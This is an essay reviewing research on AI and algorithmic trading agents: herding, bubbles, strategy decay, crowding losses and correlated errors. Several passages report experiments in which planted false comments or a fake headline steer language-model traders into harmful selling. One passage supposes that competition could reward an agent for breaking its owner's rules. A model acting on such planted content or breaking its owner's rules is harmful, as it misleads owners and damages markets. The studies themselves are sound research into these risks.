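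The models avoided herding partly because they overlooked what others knew. In about two-thirds of decisions, they estimated the asset's value from their own signal alone. In one session, four sales in a row had pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent with an unfavorable signal reasoned that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, valued it at 30 and bought. If the price correctly reflected the earlier trades, the unfavorable signal should have lowered the agent's estimate to about 7.

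When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the average payoff in the second version rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Other changes in wording lowered performance. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signal every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

Hansen and Lee stress that they were not modelling a realistic market. Even so, their study supports part of the equilibrium view, since agents that use their own information bring more information into the market. But most of the models failed to take the past trades into account. Competition would remove this shared error only if some other trader did take them into account and had enough money to profit from doing so.

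### When language-model traders form bubbles

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran nearly the same market as Henning and colleagues, with 14 models and 20 rounds instead of 30. The instructions stated that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times. The average price across all the models still rose above 14 and then fell back, as it does with people.

The results behind this average varied widely by model. DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14, while the typical gap was more than 10 for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The later Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only about 0.2, but newer models weren't always better, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest models in any of these three experiments date from 2025, so the rankings are weak evidence about the agents now in use.

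Two of the models appear in both asset-market studies, with very different results in each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical gap rose from 0.7 to 4.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.9 to 5.3. The studies differed in market length, instruction wording and other details, and neither shows which difference caused the change. The safest reading is that accurate pricing depends on the particular combination of model, instructions and market, so an owner can't assume it will carry over to a slightly different setting.

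Ouyang and Sui also traced how the bubbles grew. After a price rise, agents forecast further rises and bought, and an excess of buy orders tended to push the next price higher. In their written plans, agents often acknowledged that the share was overpriced and said they would sell it to someone else later. This strategy can be profitable for one agent if the overpricing lasts long enough, but it also keeps the price too high.

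The rules of the market made correction difficult. In both studies, agents could sell only shares they owned and buy only with cash they had. A sceptical agent could sell its four shares at 20, six above their true value of 14, but after that it had no way to push the price down. When all the agents were copies of one model, there might also be no sceptic. Mixing models sometimes helped. Prices stayed much closer to 14 in a market shared by DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini than in one with GPT-4o Mini alone. In other pairings, the bubble-prone model drew the steadier one into a bubble.

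Telling every agent to follow price trends also enlarged the bubbles, while directing agents back to the share's value shrank them. So language-model traders can keep a market stable, but competition alone does not ensure that they will. Someone has to be able to see the error, have the means to trade against it, and prefer correcting it now to profiting from it for longer.

### Why a stable population can contain unreliable agents

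A population of agents can be stable even if each agent is unreliable, meaning that it is unlikely to complete its task. Suppose ten equally good agents bid for every contract, and none could gain by changing its method. Prices would hardly move and each agent would win a tenth of the contracts year after year, which means it would fail at nine out of ten contested steps.

Conversely, an agent far ahead of its rivals may win nearly every contest while they are still changing their methods to catch up. Its high success rate would be a sign that the population had not yet reached equilibrium.

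Stability does give an owner a steady success rate, even if that rate is low. The owner can measure it once and use it for planning.

How much an agent benefits from competition also depends on how its owner defines success. An agent told to buy 400 shares at a fair price benefits when other agents keep the market liquid and its prices accurate. Accurate prices do not help an agent told to earn more than the market average, because they leave it fewer mistakes to exploit. Competition can make the first task easier and the second almost impossible, so evidence that markets of AI agents are stable does not show how reliable any one agent will be.

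### Where the two views disagree

Both views expect an agent's advantage over its rivals to fade, but they disagree about the cause and the consequences. A trading strategy may become less profitable because rivals have overtaken it, or because they have corrected the mistake it exploited. The equilibrium view assumes that agents differ enough to correct one another, so it is weaker if they act alike. A better model may be worth little once rivals have it too, or it may keep improving results for everyone. If competition steadily removes errors, failures should be small and frequent, but a population that looks stable could also fail suddenly. It is also unclear what outcomes learning agents settle on, since low regret does not rule out outcomes that are bad for them or their customers. Finally, competition may reward an agent for breaking its owner's rules, in which case it might not keep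 behaving safely even where prices remain stable.

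## Why trading strategies stop working

Strategy decay is the fall in a trading strategy's returns after people discover it, publish it or start using it widely. In both the arms-race view and the equilibrium view, rivals cause this decay. But returns may also fall without rivals if the strategy was never as good as it looked in testing. Similarly, when an AI agent does worse in use than it did in a test, the cause may be other agents or a test that overstated how good it was.

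### Returns before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff tried to work out how much of the decay comes from informed trading. They collected 97 characteristics that peer-reviewed studies had found to predict share returns, such as a company's size or the recent rise in its share price. For each one, they built a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest, meaning it sells borrowed shares and profits if their price falls.

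They then divided each portfolio's history into three periods: the years covered by the original study's data (27 on average), the gap between the end of that data and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication (13 on average). The typical portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the first period. Compared with that, its monthly return was 0.15 percentage points (26%) lower in the gap before publication and 0.34 points (58%) lower after publication.

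Few traders had read the studies before publication, so the 26% fall in returns on new data during that period should mostly reflect luck in the original data. After publication, returns were 58% lower, both because that luck was gone and because readers traded on the findings. The difference of 32 percentage points is the estimated effect of that trading. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper bound on the effect of luck because some investors see drafts before publication, so the 32 points are a lower bound on the effect of trading.

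The split is imprecise. Based on the study's standard errors, the 26% could be anything from about zero to 52%, although the further drop after publication was statistically significant. The researchers also checked whether returns had fallen everywhere as trading became cheaper. When they compared each portfolio only with the others in the same month, the drop after publication was still 53%.

Some of the returns remained, although none would have if the predictors had been pure luck. The returns also fell too much to be only a fair reward for risk, because investors would still demand that reward after reading about it.

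Other patterns also point to informed trading. Arbitrage, or trading to profit from a wrong price, is costly when shares are hard to trade or their prices move a lot for reasons specific to the company. Traders should therefore correct less of the error in such shares, and portfolios concentrated in them did earn more after publication. Before publication, short sellers were slightly more active in the shares that the strategies would sell than in those they would buy, and that difference more than tripled afterwards. The returns of published strategies also began to rise and fall together, which suggests that the same traders held them. Sharing positions in this way exposes those traders to sudden losses.

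As further support, McLean and Pontiff point out that predictors with larger original returns lost more. They suggest that the most profitable strategies attract the most money. But luck would produce the same pattern, because the largest returns are the most likely to be partly luck. For each extra percentage point of monthly return in the original data, returns fell by an extra 0.53 points before publication and 0.55 points after it. Nearly all of the effect was therefore present before most traders could have read the studies.

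### Strategies fitted to noise

The rival explanation is overfitting, which means choosing a strategy partly because of chance patterns in the test data. If researchers test 1,000 worthless signals at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to work. Luck can also make genuine signals look better than they are. Suppose many strategies really earn 0.4% a month, and luck adds or removes 0.2 points in any one sample. If journals publish only the ones that seem to earn 0.6%, the published strategies will earn a third less on average in new data, even if nobody trades on them.

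Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, compared the two explanations using 72 published strategies. They found that performance, measured by the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility), fell by 43% after publication. They then looked for strategy features that predicted the size of the fall.

Some of these features were signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or a result that depended on a few shares. To detect this dependence, the researchers removed the 0.1% of observations that had helped a strategy most and recalculated its Sharpe ratio. Other features measured how easily traders could exploit a strategy, such as whether it used large companies' shares, which are cheap to trade.

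Publication year alone explained 30% of the variation in decay, the signs of overfitting explained 15%, and the arbitrage variables, which measure how easy a strategy was to exploit, explained 11%. All of them together explained 47%. Without the arbitrage variables the figure was still 45%, so they added very little to the other two.

That result supports overfitting, but less strongly than the percentages alone would indicate. Publication year was the best predictor, with the fall about five percentage points larger for each later year, but this pattern fits both overfitting and arbitrage. Later researchers may have had to search harder among fewer genuine signals, or hedge funds may have become quicker to copy what they read. The arbitrage variables measure how easy a strategy was to copy, not how much money was invested in copying it, and the combined comparison covered only 55 strategies.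 Falck and colleagues conclude that both overfitting and arbitrage contribute to the fall.

Researchers developed these strategies on American data, so foreign markets provide a separate test. In eight markets outside the United States, the strategies kept about 40% of their original Sharpe ratio on average, after an adjustment for the smaller number of shares. This doesn't settle why the strategies weakened, because the data ran from 2002 to 2018, when traders who had read the American studies could already have been using the same strategies abroad.

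### Predictors that a computer found

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compares published trading strategies with unpublished ones. The researchers had a computer build 29,000 ratios from company accounts without any theory about which should matter. For each of about 200 published predictors, they picked the ratios whose average return over the original study's period was more than twice its standard error. After that period, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the computer-built ratios kept 51%.

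The data-mined ratios held up no better than the published strategies, even though there was no article about most of them, so publication by itself seems to explain little of the decay. Informed trading could still be a cause, because funds can search company accounts too. Many of the best ratios captured ideas that researchers published decades later, such as betting against companies that invest heavily.

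Chen and colleagues also took the 20 types of ratio that had worked best from 1963 to 1980 and averaged each over 65 versions. Average returns did not fall from 1981 to 2004, but from 2005 to 2022 they were about 40% of their 1963–1980 level. Overfitting would have lowered returns as soon as the strategies were applied to new data, so a change in the market more likely explains the later decline. The researchers cite earlier work that attributes this change to the internet and to investors learning from academic studies.

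The timing of a decline in returns can be better evidence of its cause than the size of the decline. If a strategy has lost half its return, half of the original return could have been luck, or the strategy could have worked fully for two decades before other traders discovered it.

### Live launches and a forecasting model

Banks and asset managers sell ready-made strategies using backtests, which simulate how a strategy's rules would have performed on past data. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) followed 1,726 such strategies from ten institutions. Adjusted to the same level of risk, the average strategy had a simulated return of 4.1% in the year before launch and a live return of 1.0% in the year after, a drop of 3.1 percentage points. The drop was 2.1 points between the six months before launch and the six months after.

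The drop depended heavily on when a strategy launched. Those launched after the strongest runs for their type lost roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points, while those launched after the weakest runs gained slightly. So even without overfitted rules or rivals, a sound strategy can look better than it is because the test happened to cover a good year for its type.

Liu also looked for effects of crowding, where many agents hold the same positions or follow the same rule. The number of similar strategies launched in the same year had no direct effect on average decay. The only significant result was that backtests predicted the first six months of live returns somewhat better when there were more launches. Liu interprets this as a sign of short-lived crowding, but crowding would more plausibly make backtests less predictive. The number of launches is also a poor measure of how much money follows a strategy,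 so the lack of a direct effect is only weak evidence that crowding does no harm.

Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, studied strategies based on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to their own purposes. One such model, TimesFM-v1, forecasts sequences of numbers such as prices. Zhang retuned it every week on the latest twelve months of data and simulated trades at one-second intervals. The strategy's Sharpe ratio still fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The weekly retuning should have kept the model up to date, so the decline suggests that fewer profitable patterns were left to find.

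Zhang attributes the decline to traders adopting such models but did not measure how many had. The decline began before TimesFM-v1 was publicly released and showed no sudden change when that model or its successor came out. Users of other forecasting models could have had the same effect. The early results may also have been inflated, because they cover months before the model's release and its training data might have included information from that time.

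### The prediction of an 18-month half-life

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, provide a framework for how AI might speed up decay. They define a signal's half-life, h, as the time it takes to lose half of its excess return:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI traders, and δ is the extra decay they cause. The extra decay increases with the share of institutions that use AI, the similarity of their predictions and how aggressively they trade.

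In the model, if there are no AI traders and the decay rate θ is 0.012 a month, a strategy's return halves in 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI and the similarity of their predictions is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the half-life falls to about 18 months. After three years, the strategy would keep 65% of its original return in the first case but only 25% in the second.

The formula gives a half-life of 18 months because Meng and Chen chose δ to match that figure, so it is not a measurement. They describe 18 months as the actual half-life of recent strategies, but the fund returns they present come from a simulation, as does their result that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024. They did use real annual reports to count AI-related terms, and found that these became more than 50 times as frequent over the same period, but a company can mention AI without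 using it to trade.

It is also doubtful that, as the formula implies, AI traders add nothing to the decay if the errors in their predictions are unrelated. If they have all noticed the same wrong price, their trades should still correct it.

The framework predicts that as more funds adopt AI, their returns will become more alike and the signals that most of them share will fade first. Real data could contradict both predictions. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their simulations cannot establish that AI causes the decay.

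### Overfitted scores and adapted rivals

None of these studies is about AI agents in general, but an agent's score can fall for the same reasons. Suppose an owner tests 50 versions of an agent's instructions on 100 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. If their results are independent, the best version will score about 71% by luck. When the owner deploys that version, it succeeds 60% of the time from the first day, and rivals play no part in the drop.

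Suppose the owner of an agent that bids for contracts tests it properly and measures a 60% success rate. In its first month, the agent wins as often as expected. Competing agents then learn how it sets its prices and start bidding just below them. By the sixth month its success rate has fallen to 45%, although neither the agent nor the kind of contract has changed.

Overfitting and adaptation by rivals call for different remedies. To correct for overfitting, the owner needs new test tasks that nobody used for tuning, and should either try fewer versions or discount the best score according to how many were tried. This gives a more accurate estimate of the agent's performance, but only against the rivals in the test. Once rivals have adapted, the owner has to retest the agent at regular intervals and update it. Keeping the agent's methods private or varying its behaviour may also help by giving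 rivals less to learn from.

A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. An owner who blames rivals for an overfitted score may retune the agent every week on a handful of recent results, fitting it to new chance patterns each time. An owner who blames overfitting when rivals have adapted may run a much larger test against the same old opponents, which would only measure more precisely how well the agent does against rivals it no longer meets.

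### A test that separates the causes

To tell the causes apart, an owner can save a copy of the agent at launch, along with copies of its rivals, and later change one thing at a time. In this invented example, the same old agent does all four sets of runs:

| Tasks | Conditions | Rivals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test tasks | As at launch | Saved copies | 70% |
| New tasks | As at launch | Saved copies | 62% |
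| New tasks | Current | Saved copies | 59% |
| New tasks | Current | Current versions | 48% |

The agent loses 22 points in total. It loses eight on new tasks of the same kind because of overfitting, and three because of changes other than its rivals' behavior, such as higher prices or new software. It loses the remaining 11 because its rivals adapt. A better test before launch would have revealed only the eight-point loss from overfitting.

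Some of the saved rivals should be ones that the agent never met during tuning. Otherwise, the owner could mistake overfitting for adaptation, because an agent that learned to exploit the quirks of a few opponents would have lost to almost any others even at launch. The saved rivals also have to be working programs that start each run with the memory they had at launch, because recordings of their past moves cannot respond when the agent does something new.

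The owner can add a fifth set of runs in which an updated agent faces the current rivals. If it succeeds 58% of the time, the update has recovered most of the success rate the agent lost when its rivals adapted. If it still succeeds only 48% of the time, the update has not helped.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point drop, such a test would need about 320 independent runs against the saved rivals and another 320 against the current ones. That is practical for a negotiation that lasts minutes but not for a project that takes days. Owners may also be unable to save copies of their rivals, which often belong to other companies and run on models that developers later withdraw. Older models that are still available could serve as rough substitutes.

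Researchers don't have even a rough way to test whether an old trading strategy would still beat the traders of, say, 1995, so McLean and Pontiff had to rely on the few years between the end of a study's data and its publication.

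## Losses from crowding when many agents act alike

Strategies usually take years to decay, but a crowded one can lose a lot of money in days because one agent's forced sale can trigger more. An owner who examines only one agent can easily miss this danger because it depends on how many other agents use the same strategy.

### How forced selling spread in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds, which use computer models to choose investments, suddenly lost money. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. Most of the worst-hit funds were market-neutral, meaning that they balanced shares they owned against shares they had sold short, so that gains and losses from overall market moves would largely cancel out. The overall stock market moved little on the first two days of heavy losses, and other kinds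 of hedge fund reported no major losses on those days.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that the losses began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because its lenders demanded money after losses on mortgage-related investments, and closed a portfolio of shares unrelated to mortgages. It sold the shares it owned, which fell in price, and bought back those it had sold short, which rose. Other funds had built similar portfolios with similar models, so they lost money on both groups of shares. On 8 and 9 August many of them cut their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same direction. Prices largely recovered on 10 August, but funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

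Leverage can force a fund to make large trades after a small loss. Suppose a fund has $25 million of its own money, owns $100 million of shares and has sold another $100 million short, so its positions total eight times its capital. If the shares it owns fall by 1% and the shares it has sold short rise by 1%, it loses $2 million. To get back to eight times its remaining $23 million, it has to reduce its positions from $200 million to $184 million. The $2 million loss has led to $16 million of trades, all of which hurt any other fund with the same positions.

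Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy on about 3,700 American shares. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The strategy earns money when price moves reverse and loses money when they continue, as they do while someone is selling off a large portfolio. Its losses can therefore reveal a large sale that outsiders cannot observe.

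The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on 7 August, 2.83% on 8 August and 2.86% on 9 August, although its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%. It then gained 5.92% on 10 August and finished the week down 0.43%. These figures assume positions of twice the fund's capital. With positions of eight times its capital, a fund forced to sell on the evening of 9 August would have lost about 27%, while one that could hold its positions through the end of the week would have lost less than 2%.

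The rebound is the best evidence of forced selling. If the funds' models had stopped working, or if there had been bad news about the companies, prices probably would not have rebounded so quickly.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to find out when the selling happened. They found a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from when the market opened until 1 p.m. The second came a day before the simulated strategy's first heavy loss. Market makers also seem to have withdrawn money starting on 8 August, leaving fewer traders to absorb the sales. Funds had started closing similar positions in July and continued until the end of the year.

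The strategy's declining returns may have made the crash worse. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo argue that as profits shrank, funds borrowed more to keep their returns attractive, while more money flowed into the same kind of strategy. The simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier hedge-fund crisis.

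They call their explanation tentative and their evidence indirect. They could not see who sold first or why, and the funds' real portfolios may have differed a lot from the simulated one. But the simulated losses and rebound fell on the same days as the reported ones, and the later trading data also point to forced selling.

The episode exposes a weakness in the equilibrium view, which relies on well-funded traders to correct wrong prices. In August 2007 many of the traders best placed to do this held the same positions and were selling them. Prices corrected within days, but too late for funds that could not hold their positions that long.

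### Quant-fund losses in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds have had several smaller drawdowns, or falls from a peak, since the spread of language models. Goldman Sachs, which serves many hedge funds and can see much of their trading, estimated that they lost 4.2% from June to late July 2025. American shares rose by about 8% over the same period, and managers who pick shares by judgement avoided similar losses.

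MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) examines why quantitative funds lost money that summer. Shares that many investors had sold short had risen strongly, which hurt funds betting against them. MSCI, which sells indices and risk models, also measured how closely shares with similar characteristics moved together. Crowded shares tend to move together because the same funds buy and sell them. This correlation fell over the summer, as it would if funds were closing shared positions. MSCI could not see the funds' holdings, but Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) cites a Goldman note with a similar account, in which funds lost money while trying to leave crowded trades.

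More drawdowns followed in October 2025 and January 2026 (Hedgeweek, 2026). Goldman put the January loss at around 1% over ten days, while UBS estimated that funds focused on American shares lost about 2.8% in two weeks. Goldman's analysts again blamed crowded trades and short positions, along with unusual moves in individual shares.

Between 22 June and early July 2026, quantitative funds lost about 3% of their value, which cut their average return for the year from 14.4% to 10.8%. *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (Mackenzie and Cooper) reports that Goldman also linked this loss to crowded positions. The "AI selloff" was a fall in the shares of AI-related companies, not selling by AI programs. Managers who pick shares by judgement lost 2.2% in the same period.

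The losses of October 2026 were broader still. On 22 October, quantitative funds, stock pickers and funds that combine many strategies all lost more than 1% on the same day for the first time since the pandemic, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens*. But some computer-driven firms gained that month. D. E. Shaw's Composite fund rose 0.7% and Quantedge rose 7.2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026).

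These episodes are good evidence that crowding still causes losses, but they provide little evidence about AI agents. None of the reports compares funds that use language models with funds that don't. Quantitative funds were already crowded in 2007, and in 2026 human stock pickers lost money as well. AI may have indirectly made funds more alike if their analysts now use the same few models for research, but the reports did not measure this.

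AI agents probably made few of the trades. In *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. She warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features of agents lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash.

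### Why more agents do not average out a shared error

When traders make unrelated mistakes, some pay too much and others too little, so many of the mistakes cancel out and the price ends up close to the true value. Shared mistakes do not cancel out, no matter how many traders there are.

Suppose each of N agents makes errors with variance s, and the errors of any two agents have an average correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

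(1 − r)s/N + rs

The formula comes from adding up the N errors, finding the variance of the total and dividing by N². The variance of the total is the sum of N terms of size s, one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of size rs, one for each ordered pair. As N grows, the first part of the formula shrinks towards zero but the second part, rs, stays the same, so adding agents cannot bring the result below rs.

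Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated both quantities for language models making trading decisions. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives these values:

| Number of agents | Variance with correlation 0.48 | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
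| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0 |

Increasing the number of agents from one to ten removes almost half of the variance, but increasing it from ten to a million removes only a tenth of what is left. Even an unlimited number of these agents would average out their errors only about as well as two independent ones.

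A model upgrade can therefore make the group worse even when it makes each agent more accurate. In an invented example, an upgrade reduces each agent's variance from 0.021 to 0.015 but raises the correlation from 0.48 to 0.8, so the floor rises from 0.010 to 0.012. Testing the agents one at a time would reveal the lower variance but not the higher floor.

### Whether more capable models act more alike

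Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each scenario, they averaged five answers from each model. They then removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, and measured how closely the rest matched between each pair of models.

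The remainders matched more closely for more capable models. A pair's average score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, together with whether the two models came from the same company, explained 58% of the variation in correlation. Replacing the test scores with ratings based on users' preferences lowered this to 47.5%. Capability significantly predicted correlation in both cases, but coming from the same company did not.

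This evidence is weaker than the significance tests make it look. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six, so one unusual model can affect nearly a third of the data. Only about three pairs had both models from the same company, which is too few to rule out an effect of sharing a developer.

The remainders also aren't necessarily errors. If two models both buy because analysts are optimistic, their remainders will match even if buying is sensible. More capable models may also give steadier answers, which would raise the measured correlation without any change in their opinions. Ross and colleagues report a trend only in the correlation, but the floor rises with capability only if the correlation increases faster than the variance falls. The experiment therefore does not establish that better models raise the floor.

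### Shared information, accurate and false

The same researchers then put language models into a simulated market for a single share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Each agent received a noisy estimate of the value, while the other traders bought and sold at random. Each market used copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The researchers ran every condition five times.

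Prices became more accurate as language models replaced random traders. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected wrong prices more slowly. Acting alike helped here because the experiment told the agents roughly what the share was worth, which also makes it unsurprising that they did better than random traders.

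In the last experiment, every agent also read eight comments each round that said the estimate was 25–30% too high and told it to trade on a lower one. The average error rose with the proportion of language models among the traders. When all the traders were language models, the error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. For example, when the true value jumped to 120 while the price was near 100, agents that believed the comments thought the share was worth less than 100 and sold it. 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With harmless comments, the figure was 100% for all three.

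In Hansen and Lee's earlier experiment, language models rarely copied other traders. But agents that read the same false comments act alike even if they don't watch one another.

Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times, but the effect is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The artificial comments are a bigger problem. Real investors seldom read eight unanimous opinions every round with instructions to follow them, and no one in this market had both better information and the money to trade against the error. The experiment is good evidence that shared false information can turn accurate agents into harmful ones, but it cannot show how often this would happen. Less extreme misinformation may be enough. Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that a single fake headline led three newer models to sell their entire holding of a share.

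### Simultaneous selling by AI wealth managers

Agents can also act alike because they follow the same risk rules. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage households' savings. The market consisted of shares in 20 large American companies, with price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. In the standard version, the agents managed 5% of the market. They were programs with fixed rules, not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on the correlation Ross and colleagues measured.

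One chatbot provider had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026. With that market share, the agents' opinions were about as diverse as those of two independent investors, however many households they served. Spreading use equally across a very large number of providers would raise this only to the equivalent of 3.5 investors. This result relies on the same correlation of 0.48 as the variance floor, so it isn't independent support for that floor.

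In the simulation, the agents' risk rules caused market-wide selling, but their reliance on one provider did not. An agent that likes one share usually buys it with money from selling another, so agents with the same opinions mostly move money between shares. The whole market falls only when many agents move into cash at once, which the risk rules made them do.

Half of the agents followed a volatility target. For example, an agent that limits its portfolio's volatility to 12% a year sells a quarter of its shares if measured volatility rises to 16%. Other agents that use the same measure sell on the same day, and their sales can raise volatility further. Some agents also halved their holdings after losing more than 15% from their peak.

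In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents pushed the market down by at least 1.4%, or by at least 2.2% when they managed 15% of the market. These drops were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days.

Kohli tried several remedies and measured how much each changed that worst-case fall:

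| Remedy | Change in worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | About 0% |
| Opinions tailored more closely to each client | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over five or ten days | −24% or −36% |
| Different settings in the agents' risk rules | −43% to −52% |
| A limit on the agents' total trading on heavy days | −27% to −59% |
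| Five-day trading, different settings and a medium limit together | −63% |

The remedies that worked changed the risk rules or the timing of trades. Adding noise failed because it did not change the risk rules and made the agents trade far more. At the highest level of noise, they replaced the equivalent of their whole portfolio 11 times a year instead of about once, which cost clients around 2.3% a year. A strict trading limit worked, but it applied on more than half of all days. In the combined version, the agents rarely sold together, so the limit applied on only 0.7% of days. The combination had no measurable cost for clients.

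The best remedy also depended on the rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the agents' settings reduced the worst-case fall by 65%, because they no longer all responded to a rise in volatility in the same way. When every agent sold after a large loss, varying the settings had little effect, but spreading the trades over five days reduced the fall by 34%.

Having many providers limited the losses when one provider's model was wrong, but not when the same false news reached every provider. When Kohli gave false bad news to a provider with 80% of the agents, the market fell by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider was one of ten equals. When every provider received the false news, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, whether one provider had 80% of the agents or ten had equal shares.

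The two simulations model different situations, so their different results on whether shared opinions can move a whole market don't necessarily conflict. Ross and colleagues' simulated market had only one share, so a shared opinion about it was an opinion about the entire market, whereas Kohli's agents could choose among 20. A shared false belief that all shares are overpriced would probably cause the market-wide selling that opinions about individual shares did not.

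Kohli's figures depend heavily on the model's design. The agents never learned. The model also left out traders who would buy when the agents pushed prices too low, which would make the falls smaller, and traders who would sell early because they expected the agents to sell, which might make them larger. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. But in the 2008 replay, where prices fell more slowly, the agents sold early and bought back before the lowest point, so the final fall was slightly smaller.

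The selling rule is realistic. Funds that control their volatility sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. They sold because prices were swinging more sharply. The companies that design AI wealth managers would decide whether to give them the same rule.

### Shared failures outside trading

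None of these studies measured crowding among AI agents that do other kinds of work, but the arithmetic of shared errors applies there too. Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each complete their daily task 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, about five agents fail on a typical day, and more than 15 almost never do. If they all share the same weakness, all 100 might fail together on five days out of 100, and none on the other 95. Testing one agent alone would show 95% reliability in both cases.

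Shared errors also make backups less useful. If two agents each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail on the same task once in 400 attempts. With a correlation of 0.48, both fail about once in 40. That correlation comes from trading decisions and may be quite different for other errors, such as those in coding. An owner who wants one agent to check another should therefore measure how often the two fail on the same tasks.

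When agents share a resource, acting alike can also make each of them less reliable. If a server fails and 1,000 agents all retry exactly one minute later, they may overload it again, although it could have handled the same requests spread over ten minutes. Giving each agent a different waiting time would help in the same way as varying the wealth managers' risk rules. Switching half the agents to another company's model would not help if they still waited exactly one minute. As in the minority game, where the less crowded side wins, the best time to retry depends on what the other agents choose.

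## What a better model is worth when rivals have it too

In the earlier example, one bidder gained an advantage at the contested step but lost it once the other caught up. Some contested steps instead reward an agent for choosing differently from the others, such as by picking a server that few of them are using. Agents that run the same model often make the same choice, so an upgrade can leave everyone who has it worse off at these steps.

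### Why a rule that everyone follows defeats itself

The classic example is the El Farol problem, from Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 turn up, but people know only how many came in past weeks. No forecast, however sophisticated, can be right if everyone shares it. If they all expect 30 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 90, nobody does.

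Arthur simulated people who each had a random selection of simple rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and who acted on whichever rule had been most accurate so far. Attendance went up and down but averaged 60. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who had spotted one changed their plans. This balance depends on the rules making different predictions, though. If every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

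Challet and Zhang simplified this into the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players each pick one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. They know only which side won each of the last M rounds. Each player holds a few randomly drawn tables that name a side for every possible M-round history, and uses the table that would have won most often so far. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win, and a more lopsided split means fewer winners.

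When players with different memories competed, those with longer memories won more often, although the benefit levelled off at a memory of about six rounds. Challet and Zhang also ran a version in which a copy of the best player regularly replaced the worst. When the copies sometimes had a new table, the splits became more even over time. Exact copies turned the population into clones of one player, and the result was "tremendous waste" because that player's tables had worked well only while others held different ones.

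Longer memory does not always help either. *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces* reports that players whose memories were too long for the size of the group did substantially worse than players with shorter memories.

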